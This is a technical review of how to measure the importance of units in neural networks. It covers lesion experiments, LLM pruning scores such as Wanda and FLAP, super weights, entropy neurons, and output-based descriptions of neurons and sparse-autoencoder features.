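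Meyes and colleagues measured how much a unit's incoming weights changed during training by testing statistically whether the weights before and after could have come from the same distribution. The more clearly the two sets differed, the more accuracy the network tended to lose when the unit was removed. Four units whose weights had not changed significantly were also among the least important. The general trend held for 400 units in 20 networks with different starting weights.

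This trend may result from how networks learn. Training adjusts a unit's incoming weights using an error signal that travels backwards through its outgoing weights. In a network of ReLUs, like this one, the adjustment is also zero on any input for which the unit is inactive. If a unit is rarely active, or its outgoing weights stay near zero, its incoming weights therefore change slowly. If this is the reason for the trend, the change in the incoming weights reflects the unit's activity and outgoing weights throughout training, and is not a third cause of importance. Meyes and colleagues did not test this explanation.

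### Six measures compared on the same lesions

*Shannon observables* (Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues, 2025, later revised) makes the most direct comparison. It measures the damage from 150 lesions and tests six possible predictors of that damage on the same data, including the outgoing weights.

Their network classifies MNIST digits and has five hidden layers, the last three of which have only five neurons each. They trained it ten times from different random starting weights, and the trained networks classified 95.5% of new digits correctly. They set each neuron in the three small layers to zero, one at a time, and recorded the drop in accuracy on 60,000 test images. The average lesion lowered accuracy by between 2.8 and 16.9 percentage points, depending on the layer.

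Five of the predictors are standard. The incoming and outgoing norms measure the overall size of the weights into and out of a neuron, each calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The next two are the mean absolute value and the standard deviation of the neuron's activation. The fifth, Taylor saliency, is the average absolute value of the product of the activation and the gradient of the network's error.

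The sixth, vulnerability, is their own. It measures how much of a layer's information about the digit would be lost without the neuron:

vulnerability = (information in all five neurons − information in the other four) / information in all five neurons

Information is the reduction in uncertainty about the digit, measured in bits. Suppose all five activations together provide 3.2 bits, and the four other than the neuron's provide 2.4 bits. The neuron's vulnerability is then (3.2 − 2.4)/3.2 = 0.25. If two neurons always have the same activation, each has a vulnerability of zero, because the other provides the same information.

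The table gives the Spearman correlation between each predictor and the damage. Each layer has 50 neurons in total across the ten networks. An asterisk marks within-layer correlations with *p* below 0.05.

| Predictor | Third layer | Fourth layer | Fifth layer | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47* | 0.61* | 0.83* | 0.72 |
| Incoming norm | 0.36* | −0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
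| Outgoing norm | 0.12 | 0.57* | 0.28* | −0.40 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.40* | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Average absolute activation | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.29* | 0.13 |
| Taylor saliency | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30* | −0.30 |

For the outgoing norm, the correlations within layers are the ones to use, and they are all positive, although the correlation is −0.40 when all layers are pooled. Gutknecht and colleagues explain that the norms are not comparable between layers, because a neuron that feeds a wider layer has more outgoing weights. If all the weights were the same size, a neuron with ten of them would have a norm 1.4 times as large as a neuron with five, whatever its importance.

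The outgoing weights predict the damage better than the paper's discussion suggests. Only the incoming norm's correlation changes sign from layer to layer, although Gutknecht and colleagues say this of the weight norms in general. The outgoing norm predicted the damage well in the fourth layer, modestly in the fifth and poorly in the third. With 15 tests of standard predictors, one or two results with *p* just below 0.05 could easily be chance. The outgoing norm in the fourth layer is the only one of the 15 that would survive a strict correction for the number of tests, though the standard deviation in the third layer comes close.

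The activity measures did worse, and their correlations were negative in the fourth layer. Gutknecht and colleagues attribute this to saturation. The neurons use tanh, an S-shaped function that produces values between −1 and 1, and most of their activations were close to −1 or 1. Zeroing a neuron at −1 changes the next layer's input by as much as zeroing one at 1, so both count as equally active. Nearly all the neurons therefore had an average absolute activation close to 1, and this measure varied little between them.

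The standard deviation varies between saturated neurons mostly because some are more evenly split than others between activations near 1 and near −1. A neuron at 1 on half of the images and −1 on the other half has a standard deviation of 1. A neuron at 1 on 90% of the images and −1 on the rest has a standard deviation of 0.6, but zeroing either neuron removes an activation of size 1 on every image.

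This network is therefore a poor test of whether activity matters, and it favours the claim that the outgoing weights determine a neuron's importance. If every activation has a size of about 1, the size of a neuron's contribution depends almost entirely on its outgoing weights, so ranking the neurons by activation times outgoing weight would give nearly the same order as ranking them by outgoing weight alone. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) uses such a product to choose neurons, for much the same reason as Sanger did. In Gutknecht's third layer, the product would probably have failed as badly as the outgoing norm did.

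The product gives the change in what the next layer receives, but the damage also depends on how later layers respond to it. A saturated neuron in the next layer may barely respond to a large change in its input, while one near the middle of its range may respond strongly to a small change. Even for a lesion in the fifth layer, which feeds the output directly, accuracy falls only if another digit then scores higher than the correct one.

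Zeroing also gave these neurons an activation they never had before the lesion. The network rounds each activation to one of eight evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1, and the levels nearest zero are −1/7 and 1/7. Some of the damage may therefore be what Li and Janson call spoofing.

Taylor saliency takes the later layers into account through the gradient, but it did little better. Dhamdhere and colleagues had found that gradient times activation predicted the damage almost perfectly in two other networks, but they measured the drop in a score, whereas Taylor saliency uses the gradient of the error. Gutknecht and colleagues calculated Taylor saliency on the training images, 99.89% of which their networks classified correctly. When a network classifies an image correctly and confidently, the gradient of the error is close to zero, so it is probably a poor predictor of the effect of a large change.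 Saturation in the later layers would make it a worse one.

### Information that only one neuron has

Vulnerability was the only predictor with a clear positive correlation in every layer. Calculating it requires the activations and the correct digits, but no weights. Its success is hard to reconcile with the claim that the outgoing weights matter and activity does not. Rescaling a neuron would not change its vulnerability, since multiplying all its activations by the same number does not change the information they carry about the digit.

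However, vulnerability depends on the activity of the whole layer. Suppose two neurons each take the values 1 and −1 equally often, and the answer is "yes" when they agree and "no" when they differ. Neither neuron alone carries any information about the answer, so a selectivity index would be zero for both. But each has a vulnerability of 1, because losing either one destroys all the information. This supports the other half of the argument, that one unit's activity can mean little without the activity of the others.

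Gutknecht and colleagues also prove that vulnerability sets a minimum on the damage. If a neuron carries information that the others lack, no later computation can recover it. Measured as cross-entropy, the error that these networks learned to reduce, the damage has two parts:

damage = information lost + increase in the mismatch of the later layers

The information lost is the neuron's vulnerability times the total information in its layer. The mismatch is the extra error that occurs because the later layers don't make the best possible use of the information they receive. A lesion usually increases this error because the later weights are still adapted to the intact neuron. Removing one of two identical neurons loses no information but can still do damage if the later layers relied on both.

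Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one of the two most important layers of VGG-19, a large image classifier, and then retrained only the layers after it. After a single pass through the training images, accuracy was within one point of its original level. Most of the information needed for the task must therefore have survived the lesion, even though the network could not use it properly at first.

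Gutknecht and colleagues also tested the role of vulnerability by changing it. They trained new networks with a form of dropout that set one randomly chosen neuron in a layer to zero each time the network processed an image. This reduced the layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold and left the intact network's accuracy almost unchanged. Removing a neuron from such a layer then lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average. The training had also adapted the later layers to a zero in that layer, so it probably reduced the mismatch as well as the loss of information.

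This protection may not extend to larger lesions. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout to memorise random labels withstood the loss of about as many units as dropout had removed at any one time, but deteriorated quickly when more were removed. Gutknecht's team removed only one neuron at a time, as in training.

A more serious limitation is that vulnerability may be useful only in very small layers. The same team also studied a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of faces, with up to 2,048 activations in a layer. When its narrowest layer had 128 neurons, vulnerability was almost exactly zero in every layer throughout training. With that many activations, removing any one probably leaves enough to tell the training pictures apart. When every score is about zero, vulnerability cannot rank the units, even if removing some would do far more damage than removing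 others.

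## Pruning language models: small weights that carry large activations

Engineers often delete a large share of a language model's billions of weights to save memory and computing time. This practice, called pruning, is in effect a very large lesion experiment. Engineers give each weight or unit an importance score, which *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) defines as an estimate of how much worse the network would perform without it. They then delete those with the lowest scores and measure how well the remaining model works. Because engineers have tried many scores on the same models, their results show whether a score based on weights alone can work as well as one that includes activations.

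In smaller networks, engineers mostly used magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, and then retrained the network to recover lost accuracy. Retraining a large language model is rarely affordable. *SparseGPT* (2023), by Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh, was the first to delete half the weights of very large models with little loss of accuracy and no retraining. Frantar and Alistarh also found that magnitude pruning fails badly in these models, even when it removes relatively few weights.

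### Three scores

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a remedy called Wanda, from "weights and activations", in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. They reasoned that a small weight can contribute more than a large one if it multiplies a much larger activation, as in the three-unit network described earlier.

Wanda's score for a weight *w* is therefore

|*w*| × ‖*a*‖, where ‖*a*‖ = √(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …)

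Here *a*₁, *a*₂, … are the activations that the weight multiplies at successive words of a sample text. Their norm, ‖*a*‖, measures how large they are overall.

An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, delete whole units, because scattered deletions speed up a model only on special hardware. Their method, FLAP, scores a unit by

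variance of *a* × |*w*|²

where |*w*|² is the sum of the squares of the unit's outgoing weights. After deleting a unit, they add its average contribution to the biases of the next step, so the model loses only the variation around that average.

The table applies the three scores to invented units, each with one outgoing weight. FLAP calculates the variance by dividing by the number of samples minus one.

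| Unit | Activations at three words | Outgoing weight (the magnitude score) | Wanda score | FLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 20, 40 | 0.1 | 4.47 | 4 |
| Q | 0, 0.5, 1 | 2 | 2.24 | 1 |
| R | 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 5.20 | 0 |

Each method removes a different unit. Magnitude pruning removes P, which has a small weight but large activations. Wanda removes Q, which has a large weight but very small activations. FLAP removes R, because R always contributes 3 and a bias of 3 can replace it exactly.

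### Hidden units and their outgoing weights

These scores apply to any weight matrix in a language model, but they address this dispute directly in the second matrix of a feed-forward layer. The layer first computes its hidden units' activations from the model's running state. It then uses the second matrix to multiply those activations by the units' outgoing weights, and adds the results back to the running state. A score for this matrix therefore combines a hidden unit's own activation with its outgoing weights. *Cascaded Multi-Granularity Pruning for On-Device LLM Inference in Industrial IoT* (2026) writes this out when it uses Wanda's product to score whole hidden units.

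In that matrix, squaring Wanda's score and dividing by the number of words gives *w*² times the mean of *a*², which is the average squared change from zeroing one connection. Summing this over all of a unit's connections gives the zero-lesion formula derived earlier for the small network. FLAP's score is the mean-lesion formula, and its added bias has the same effect as replacing the activation with its mean. *STADE* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Alyoussef and colleagues, 2025) derives the same two formulas for single weights.

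Rescaling a hidden unit, as in the small network, would leave both of these scores unchanged but would alter its magnitude score.

### Deleting half the weights

Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights in the matrices of seven LLaMA models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. They estimated the activation norms from 128 passages of web text.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
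| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.15 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.77 | 7.54 | 5.24 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.12 | 14.89 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 4.57 | 6.37 | 5.56 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 |

Wanda did better than magnitude pruning in every model. On seven question-answering and reasoning tests, LLaMA-7B's average accuracy was 59.99% before pruning, 54.21% after Wanda and 46.94% after magnitude pruning. Wanda's advantage was smallest in the larger models of each family, so the failure of magnitude pruning doesn't simply grow with model size.

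Part of Wanda's advantage comes from which weights it compares. It deletes the lowest-scoring half of the weights into each output, whereas the magnitude pruning in the table deletes the smallest half of the weights in a whole matrix. The team therefore tested both scores on LLaMA-7B with the weights grouped in several ways.

| Weights compared with one another | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
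| All those in a matrix | 17.29 | 7.95 |
| Those entering the same output | 13.41 | 7.26 |
| Those leaving the same input | 8.86 | 8.86 |

Including the activations still made a large difference with the first two groupings. The results in the bottom row are identical because all the weights leaving one input multiply the same activation, so only their sizes can affect the ranking. This supports the earlier point that, within a single unit, the outgoing weights alone are enough to identify the connections that matter most. The same grouping also roughly halved the perplexity after magnitude pruning, so weight size is a much worse guide when the connections being ranked come from inputs that differ in how active they are.

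Wanda needs little text to measure activations. When it used activation norms from a single passage, perplexity rose only from 7.26 to 7.66. The relative sizes of a model's activations must therefore be fairly stable from one text to another.

### Massive activations and the super weight

Wanda is based on a 2022 finding by Tim Dettmers and colleagues. In language models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few features (fixed positions in the running state) hold values around 100 times as large as usual. A weight of 0.01 on such a feature contributes about as much as a weight of 1 on an ordinary one, but magnitude pruning would delete the smaller weight much sooner.

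The massive activations described at the start are a more extreme case. They exceed 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B, and Owen and colleagues note that they exceed 65,536, the limit of a common number format, in Gemma 3. In their 2024 study, Sun and colleagues distinguish them from the features Dettmers found, which are large at many words of a text, whereas a massive activation occurs at very few. The two kinds did not overlap in LLaMA2-7B or LLaMA2-13B. Zeroing the massive activations ruined the 13B model too, raising its perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729.

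These large activations appear abruptly, after the second layer in LLaMA2-7B and the fourth in LLaMA2-13B, and then stay nearly constant through most of the model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced them to individual weights. In Llama-7B, a single weight is responsible. They call it the super weight, and it is an outgoing weight of one hidden unit in an early feed-forward layer. The table shows the effect of deleting it.

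| Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 70.11% |
| Without the super weight | 1,211.11 | 35.14% |
| Without the 7,000 other largest weights | 6.08 | 69.22% |
| Without the super weight, but with the massive activation put back | 720.57 | 50.09% |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so size cannot explain the difference. The super weight matters because its hidden unit is also unusually active at certain words. The product of the weight and the unit's activation is the massive activation, and the connections that carry the running state forward preserve it through the later layers. Without the super weight, the massive activation shrank by 75%. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the deletion, its most likely next word was "the", at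 9.0%.

Restoring the massive activation recovered a little over 40% of the lost accuracy. The rest of the loss presumably comes from other words, because the weight acts at every word of a text, including those where its unit is only moderately active.

The weights' locations support this account. Apple's *The Super Weight*, a summary of the research, lists the super weight in Llama2-7B as feeding feature 2533 and the one in Llama2-13B as feeding feature 4743. Sun and colleagues had found massive activations in the same features.

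*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why these activations appear only at some words. One feature in the input to the feed-forward layer controls them. When its value is extreme enough, the layer's output is close to a mixture of a few columns of the second matrix, and the largest entries in those columns are at the features that become massive. The outgoing weights thus determine which features of the running state become massive, and the hidden units' activity determines at which words this happens.

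Magnitude pruning probably fails because it deletes many small weights that multiply unusually large features. The super weight also shows that size is a poor measure of importance, but it cannot explain this failure, because it is among the largest weights in the model and deleting the smallest half would spare it.

Other researchers have confirmed the effect in several models. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed one to six weights at the published locations in five models. Perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and became infinite in two others. In five further models, they zeroed the two largest weights instead, with no measurable effect, although the largest weights in one of them, at 1.20, exceeded OLMo-1B's 0.83.

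They conclude that not all language models have the problem. Their evidence is too weak to establish this, because nobody checked the five unaffected models for spikes in activations, which is how Yu's team had found super weights. The result does show again that weight size alone fails to identify the indispensable weights. Importance can also be concentrated in larger components. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a very small number of experts, the sub-networks in models such as OLMoE, severely harms the output.

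### Disputes over the best score

FLAP clearly beat a version of Wanda adapted to delete whole units. When An and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-7B, perplexity rose from 12.62 to 31.80 with FLAP and to 366.43 with the adapted Wanda. (These figures are not comparable with the 5.68 above, which comes from a different setup.) This does not establish that variance is the better score, because FLAP also adds the biases and chooses how much to remove from each layer.

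In *STADE*, Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues deleted weights only from the second feed-forward matrices of Llama-7B, choosing them either by Wanda's score or by one that uses the standard deviation of the activation. At 50% sparsity (the share of weights deleted), perplexity was 5.99 with Wanda's score and 5.97 with the standard-deviation score. The figures were 10.41 and 10.06 at 80%, and 44.37 and 37.10 at 90%. The standard-deviation score, which is based on the mean lesion, therefore has an advantage where the theory predicts one, but the advantage is small until few weights remain.

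Their explanation for the rest of the model is less convincing. They argue that Wanda is the best score for matrices after a normalization step because each input there averages zero. If that were so, the mean and zero lesions would be the same and both scores would delete the same weights. But in one attention matrix, at 80% sparsity, perplexity was 8.40 with Wanda and 689.74 with the standard deviation, so some of those inputs must have had averages well away from zero. Normalization adjusts the values within each word, which does not make each feature average zero over a whole text.

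FLAP's mean lesion also differs from the harmless one used by Sun and colleagues, who set each massive activation to its usual value at the word where it occurs. FLAP uses one average for all words. A unit with an activation of 2,500 at the first of 4,096 words and zero at the rest has an average of about 0.6, so replacing its activation with that average would remove almost all of the 2,500. FLAP would probably keep such a unit anyway, because its activation has very high variance.

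Several newer methods add information about how later layers respond, which the product of weight and activation leaves out. *Wanda++* (2025) adds gradients calculated within one block of the model, and *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that this improves perplexity by up to 32% over Wanda. *F-WANDA* (2026) adds a term for Fisher information, which measures how sharply the model's predictions change when a weight changes. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) argues from geometry that weight size is a sensible measure of distance when scaled by that sensitivity. All of these methods keep the weight's size and combine it with a quantity that depends on the data.

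A better-justified importance score does not always produce a better pruned model. *QK-Wanda* (2026) tested a score for the attention matrices that ignores changes shared by all of a word's attention scores, since softmax cancels them. In Llama-3.2-1B at 50% sparsity, this correction raised perplexity from 10.65 to 16.46. The paper points out that such a score estimates the effect of deleting one weight, while pruning deletes many together. The score also leaves out a later step that encodes word order.

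When pruning removes a large share of the weights, adjusting the remaining ones can matter more than the score used to choose which weights to remove. At 50% sparsity, Wanda and SparseGPT were about equal. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compared both with magnitude pruning at 60% sparsity in LLaMA-3.1-70B, using a summary measure of how much ability the model retained. Magnitude pruning reached 35.5, Wanda 64.6, and SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights, 71.4. *PALS* (2026) keeps a Wanda-type score and changes only how many weights it removes from each layer.

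Scores that ignore activations still have some uses. *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) deleted 10% of the hidden units in Llama-3.2-1B using four scores based only on incoming weights. Three of them, including the usual norm, raised perplexity on one test by two to three orders of magnitude. The fourth, which adds the sizes of a unit's most positive and most negative weights, raised it by 230%. The study tested no scores that use activations.

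Magnitude pruning beat Wanda on Gemma 3 1B at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), although the paper states that Wanda was consistently better across three small models, including this one. At 30%, perplexity rose from 64.2 to 333 with magnitude pruning and to 822 with Wanda. In Llama 3.2 1B at 50% sparsity, Wanda did better, as usual, with a perplexity of 53.1 compared with 2,583 for magnitude pruning. On balance, the evidence still favours including activations, but the size of the benefit depends on the model.

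### Average damage and meaning

A pruning score estimates average damage, which can be small for a unit with a specific and easily described role, as it was for the image classifier's bed detector. Suppose one hidden unit has an activation of 10 at one word in 10,000, always the name of a rare disease, and zero elsewhere. Another has an activation of 0.2 at every word. If their outgoing weights are the same size, the zero-lesion formula ranks the constant unit higher because its mean *a*² is 0.04, compared with 0.01 for the disease unit. The mean-lesion formula ranks the disease unit higher because the constant unit's activation has no variance. The disease unit's role can't be inferred from either score. Both formulas also square the weights, so a unit that makes a word more likely gets the same score as one that makes it less likely by the same amount.

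Borobia and colleagues studied how pruning affects more interpretable parts of a model. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to represent each of a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They trained these on the intact and pruned models and counted how many features had a close match in both.

In Gemma 3 1B at 30% sparsity, 66.9% of the features survived Wanda and 52.1% survived magnitude pruning, even though Wanda damaged the model's predictions more. Survival also did not indicate a feature's importance, since zeroing the 100 features that survived best, one at a time, affected the output about as much as zeroing the 100 that survived worst.

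Their most surprising result was that rarely active features survived far more often than common ones. After magnitude pruning of the same model, 76.0% of the rarest fifth survived, but only 14.6% of the most common fifth. They suggest that common features depend on weights that many features share. However, the matching method may partly explain the result. When they trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, fewer than 4% of the features matched. When comparing the intact and pruned models, they seem to have used the same starting point for both autoencoders. A rarely active feature changes little during training, so it might match simply because both copies stayed close to where they began.

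## Language-model neurons: what activates a unit and what it does to the output

A neuron's outgoing weights can show which words it makes more or less likely, which no pruning score can. After the last layer, the model normalises the running state, which includes every neuron's contribution, and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding, which has one column of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. The results are the logits. Multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by the same matrix gives one number for each word, which works like the neuron's vote for or against that word:

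vote = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …

direct effect on the word's logit = *a* × vote / *s*

Here the *w*s are the neuron's outgoing weights, the *u*s are the entries in the word's column, *a* is the neuron's activation, and *s* is the number the final normalisation divides the running state by. Suppose a neuron has outgoing weights of 2 and −1, the column for "an" is 1 and −1, and the column for "a" is 1 and 1. Multiplying each weight by the matching column entry and adding the results gives 3 for "an" and 1 for "a", so the neuron's activity favours "an".

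This is the contribution formula from the three-unit network, with votes in place of the weights to A and B. Votes are a simple case of virtual weights and measure only a neuron's direct effect on the output, not the effect it has by changing the activity of later layers.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) split the output of each feed-forward layer into parts that come from single neurons. They found that many of these parts promoted words that share a concept people can recognise, and used their findings to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

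*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) classifies neurons by how their output weights change the model's score for each possible next word. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a small set of words and barely changes the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the scores of a small set. In five GPT-2 Medium models, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the layers, and suppression neurons abruptly became more common in the final layers.

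Suppression neurons seem to be active when a word from their set is plausible but not certain to come next. Someone who studied only what activates such a neuron would find many passages where the word could follow, and might well conclude that the neuron predicts the word, when it actually lowers the word's logit.

### A neuron for the word "an"

English speakers choose between "a" and "an" based on the sound of the next word. GPT-2 produces one word at a time, so it has to produce "a" or "an" before the word that determines which is correct. In a 2023 hackathon project that they later extended, Miller and Neo looked for the part of GPT-2 Large that makes it produce "an".

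Their prompt described someone who picked a pear from a pear tree, then climbed an apple tree "and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", it preferred "a". They ran the lemon prompt again with one layer's activations copied from the apple prompt, and measured how much this recovered of the original difference between the logits of "an" and "a". Among the feed-forward layers, layers 0 and 31 stood out, though layer 0 is important to GPT-2 on almost any text. In layer 31, copying the activation of neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference, and copying the whole layer recovered 49%, so the layer's other neurons added nothing on balance.

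Unlike a lesion, this experiment adds activity to the neuron, so it tests whether that activity is enough to move the model towards "an", not whether the model needs the neuron to predict "an". The neuron had the same weights in both prompts, so the shift came from the change in its activation.

The weights explain why the shift was towards "an". The neuron's output weights raised the logit for "an" far more than those for ordinary words such as "any" or "had", and the few other words with large increases included "An" and "Ancients". GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn input words into vectors and to produce logits, so the neuron in effect adds the model's vector for "an" to the running state.

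Miller and Neo also ran the model on about 10 million words and word parts of ordinary text. The more active the neuron was, the more often the model's top prediction was "an", and at activations above 10 it almost always was. In the passages that activated the neuron most, "an" came next. So for this neuron, a description based on what activates it agrees with one based on its effect on the output.

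As with any outgoing weight, a large vote does not guarantee a large contribution. A neuron with a large vote for one word may also affect other words. Neuron 1921 in layer 28 has a large vote for "though", but its activity was a poor guide to whether the model would predict "though", partly because it also has a large vote for "however".

Miller and Neo therefore searched for pairs of neurons and words in which the neuron's output weights promoted the word much more than they promoted other words, and much more than other neurons' weights promoted that word. In the five best pairs in the whole model, the neuron's activity was strongly related to the model's predictions. This shows that one can tell what some neurons do from their weights, but because these pairs were the best, they don't show how many neurons this works for.

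### Large weights without votes

A few neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, have unusually large outgoing weights but hardly favour any word over another. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next words, so it is high when the model is unsure. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reasoned that, because training penalises large weights, these weights would not have stayed large unless the neurons did something useful.

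In GPT-2 Small, the running state consists of 768 numbers. Stolfo and colleagues found about a dozen directions in it that the unembedding multiplies by almost zero, and the entropy neurons add almost only to these directions. The neurons therefore have little direct effect on any logit. But the final normalisation divides the running state by its overall spread, which includes those directions. An active entropy neuron increases the spread, so the normalisation divides the running state by a larger number. The logits then move closer together, and the model becomes less confident, but the most likely word stays the same.

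In a small invented example of this mechanism, the running state has three numbers, and the normalisation divides each by the square root of the sum of their squares. The logits of A and B are 10 times the first and second normalised numbers, and the unembedding ignores the third. An entropy neuron adds 12 to the third number and nothing to the others. The table shows the effect of setting the neuron to zero, first with the divisor recalculated and then with it frozen.

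| Condition | Running state | Divisor | Logits of A and B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron intact | 3, 4, 12 | 13 | 2.31, 3.08 | 68% |
| Lesion, normalisation free | 3, 4, 0 | 5 | 6, 8 | 88% |
| Lesion, normalisation frozen | 3, 4, 0 | 13 | 2.31, 3.08 | 68% |

Stolfo and colleagues ran the same comparison on GPT-2 Small. They set one neuron at a time to its mean activation and measured the average absolute change in the model's loss, its error in predicting the next word. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, freezing the normalisation made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, the loss changed much less when the normalisation was frozen, and for some of them this direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

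The normalisation accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. The team suspects that differences in design and training explain the gap.

Two simple measures of importance can both mislead when applied to entropy neurons. The size of these neurons' outgoing weights correctly predicts a large change in the residual stream, but most of that change does not directly affect the logits. The projection of those weights onto the logits correctly predicts a small direct effect, but an experimenter who relied on it would discard neurons that the model uses.

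Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small is one of the strongest. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes" with high confidence, and the neuron's activity reduced the loss.

The neuron is also more active when text repeats, and repetition usually makes the model very confident. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model passages of 100 words or word parts, each repeated once. When they capped the neuron's activation at its first-half average, entropy in the second half fell by up to 70%. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition returned the neuron's activity almost to its earlier level. The neuron's outgoing weights thus explain how it lowers the model's confidence, and its activity determines when it does so.

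The same study describes token frequency neurons, whose output weights raise or lower each word's score in proportion to the logarithm of how common the word is. The weights of one such neuron, in Pythia 410M, raise the scores of rare words relative to common ones. Yet its activity moves the model's predictions closer to the real frequencies of words, apparently because the model otherwise predicts common words even more often than they occur. Even when a neuron's output weights have a clear pattern, their effect on the prediction depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

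### Describing units by what they do

Researchers now use language models to write short descriptions of thousands of units at a time, mostly based on the texts that activate them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such descriptions also capture what the units do to the output, using both neurons and features from sparse autoencoders. Like a neuron, each feature has incoming weights that determine when it is active and outgoing weights that determine what it adds to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activations.

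They compared three sources of evidence:

- MaxAct uses the texts that activate the unit most.
- VocabProj uses the words with the strongest votes for and against.
- TokenChange uses the words whose logits change most when the experimenter amplifies the unit in 32 random passages.

In each case, another language model turned the evidence into a description. To test a description against inputs, the team had a language model write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and checked whether the first five activated it more on average. To test it against outputs, they amplified the unit while the model wrote text. They then showed a language model the description, this text, and texts produced by amplifying two other units, and asked which text matched the description. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

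MaxAct usually did better on the input test, and the other two methods usually did better on the output test, often by large margins. Descriptions that combined all three sources consistently beat those from any single source. Success on the output test reached only about 66% for features of the running state and 45–50% for units in the feed-forward layers, so even good descriptions often failed to identify a unit's effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that this test is fairly noisy.

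One example is a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it pushes the model's output toward the idea of war. Neither fact alone shows the feature's role, but together they suggest that it helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The team compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 features. The two were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they described complementary aspects, as in the war example, and for another 23% the votes indicated a broader concept than the activating texts did. The remaining 13% had no clear relation between the two descriptions. The team included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

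Votes can also reveal inputs that a search for activating texts has missed. Researchers call a feature dead if no text in a large collection activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 dead features, using the words that VocabProj and TokenChange picked out. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features of the running state, but only 9.1% of those in the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker followed by one word, so they do not show that the features ever activate on normal text.

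### Input features and output features

Engineers use feature descriptions to choose features for steering, which means amplifying a feature to push the model's text towards a topic. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that mainly track the input from features that mainly influence the output. They calculate two scores for each feature using the 20 words it promotes most strongly.

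The input score is the share of the words that activate the feature most strongly that are also on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". They then take the word on the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions, and calculate

(1 − rank / size of the vocabulary) × probability of the word

The output score is the increase in this quantity over its value without amplification.

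A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B is active on the word "primary" and has its largest votes for the same word. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it moderately did not steer the text towards the word, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature in layer 22 has its largest votes for "hair", an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write coherently about a girl's hair.

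Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. The last third showed the reverse pattern, and the layers in between had low scores on both. Few features scored high on both. The tokens a feature's output weights promote can therefore closely match the tokens that activate it, yet fail to predict the effect of amplifying it, probably because many layers lie between an early feature and the output.

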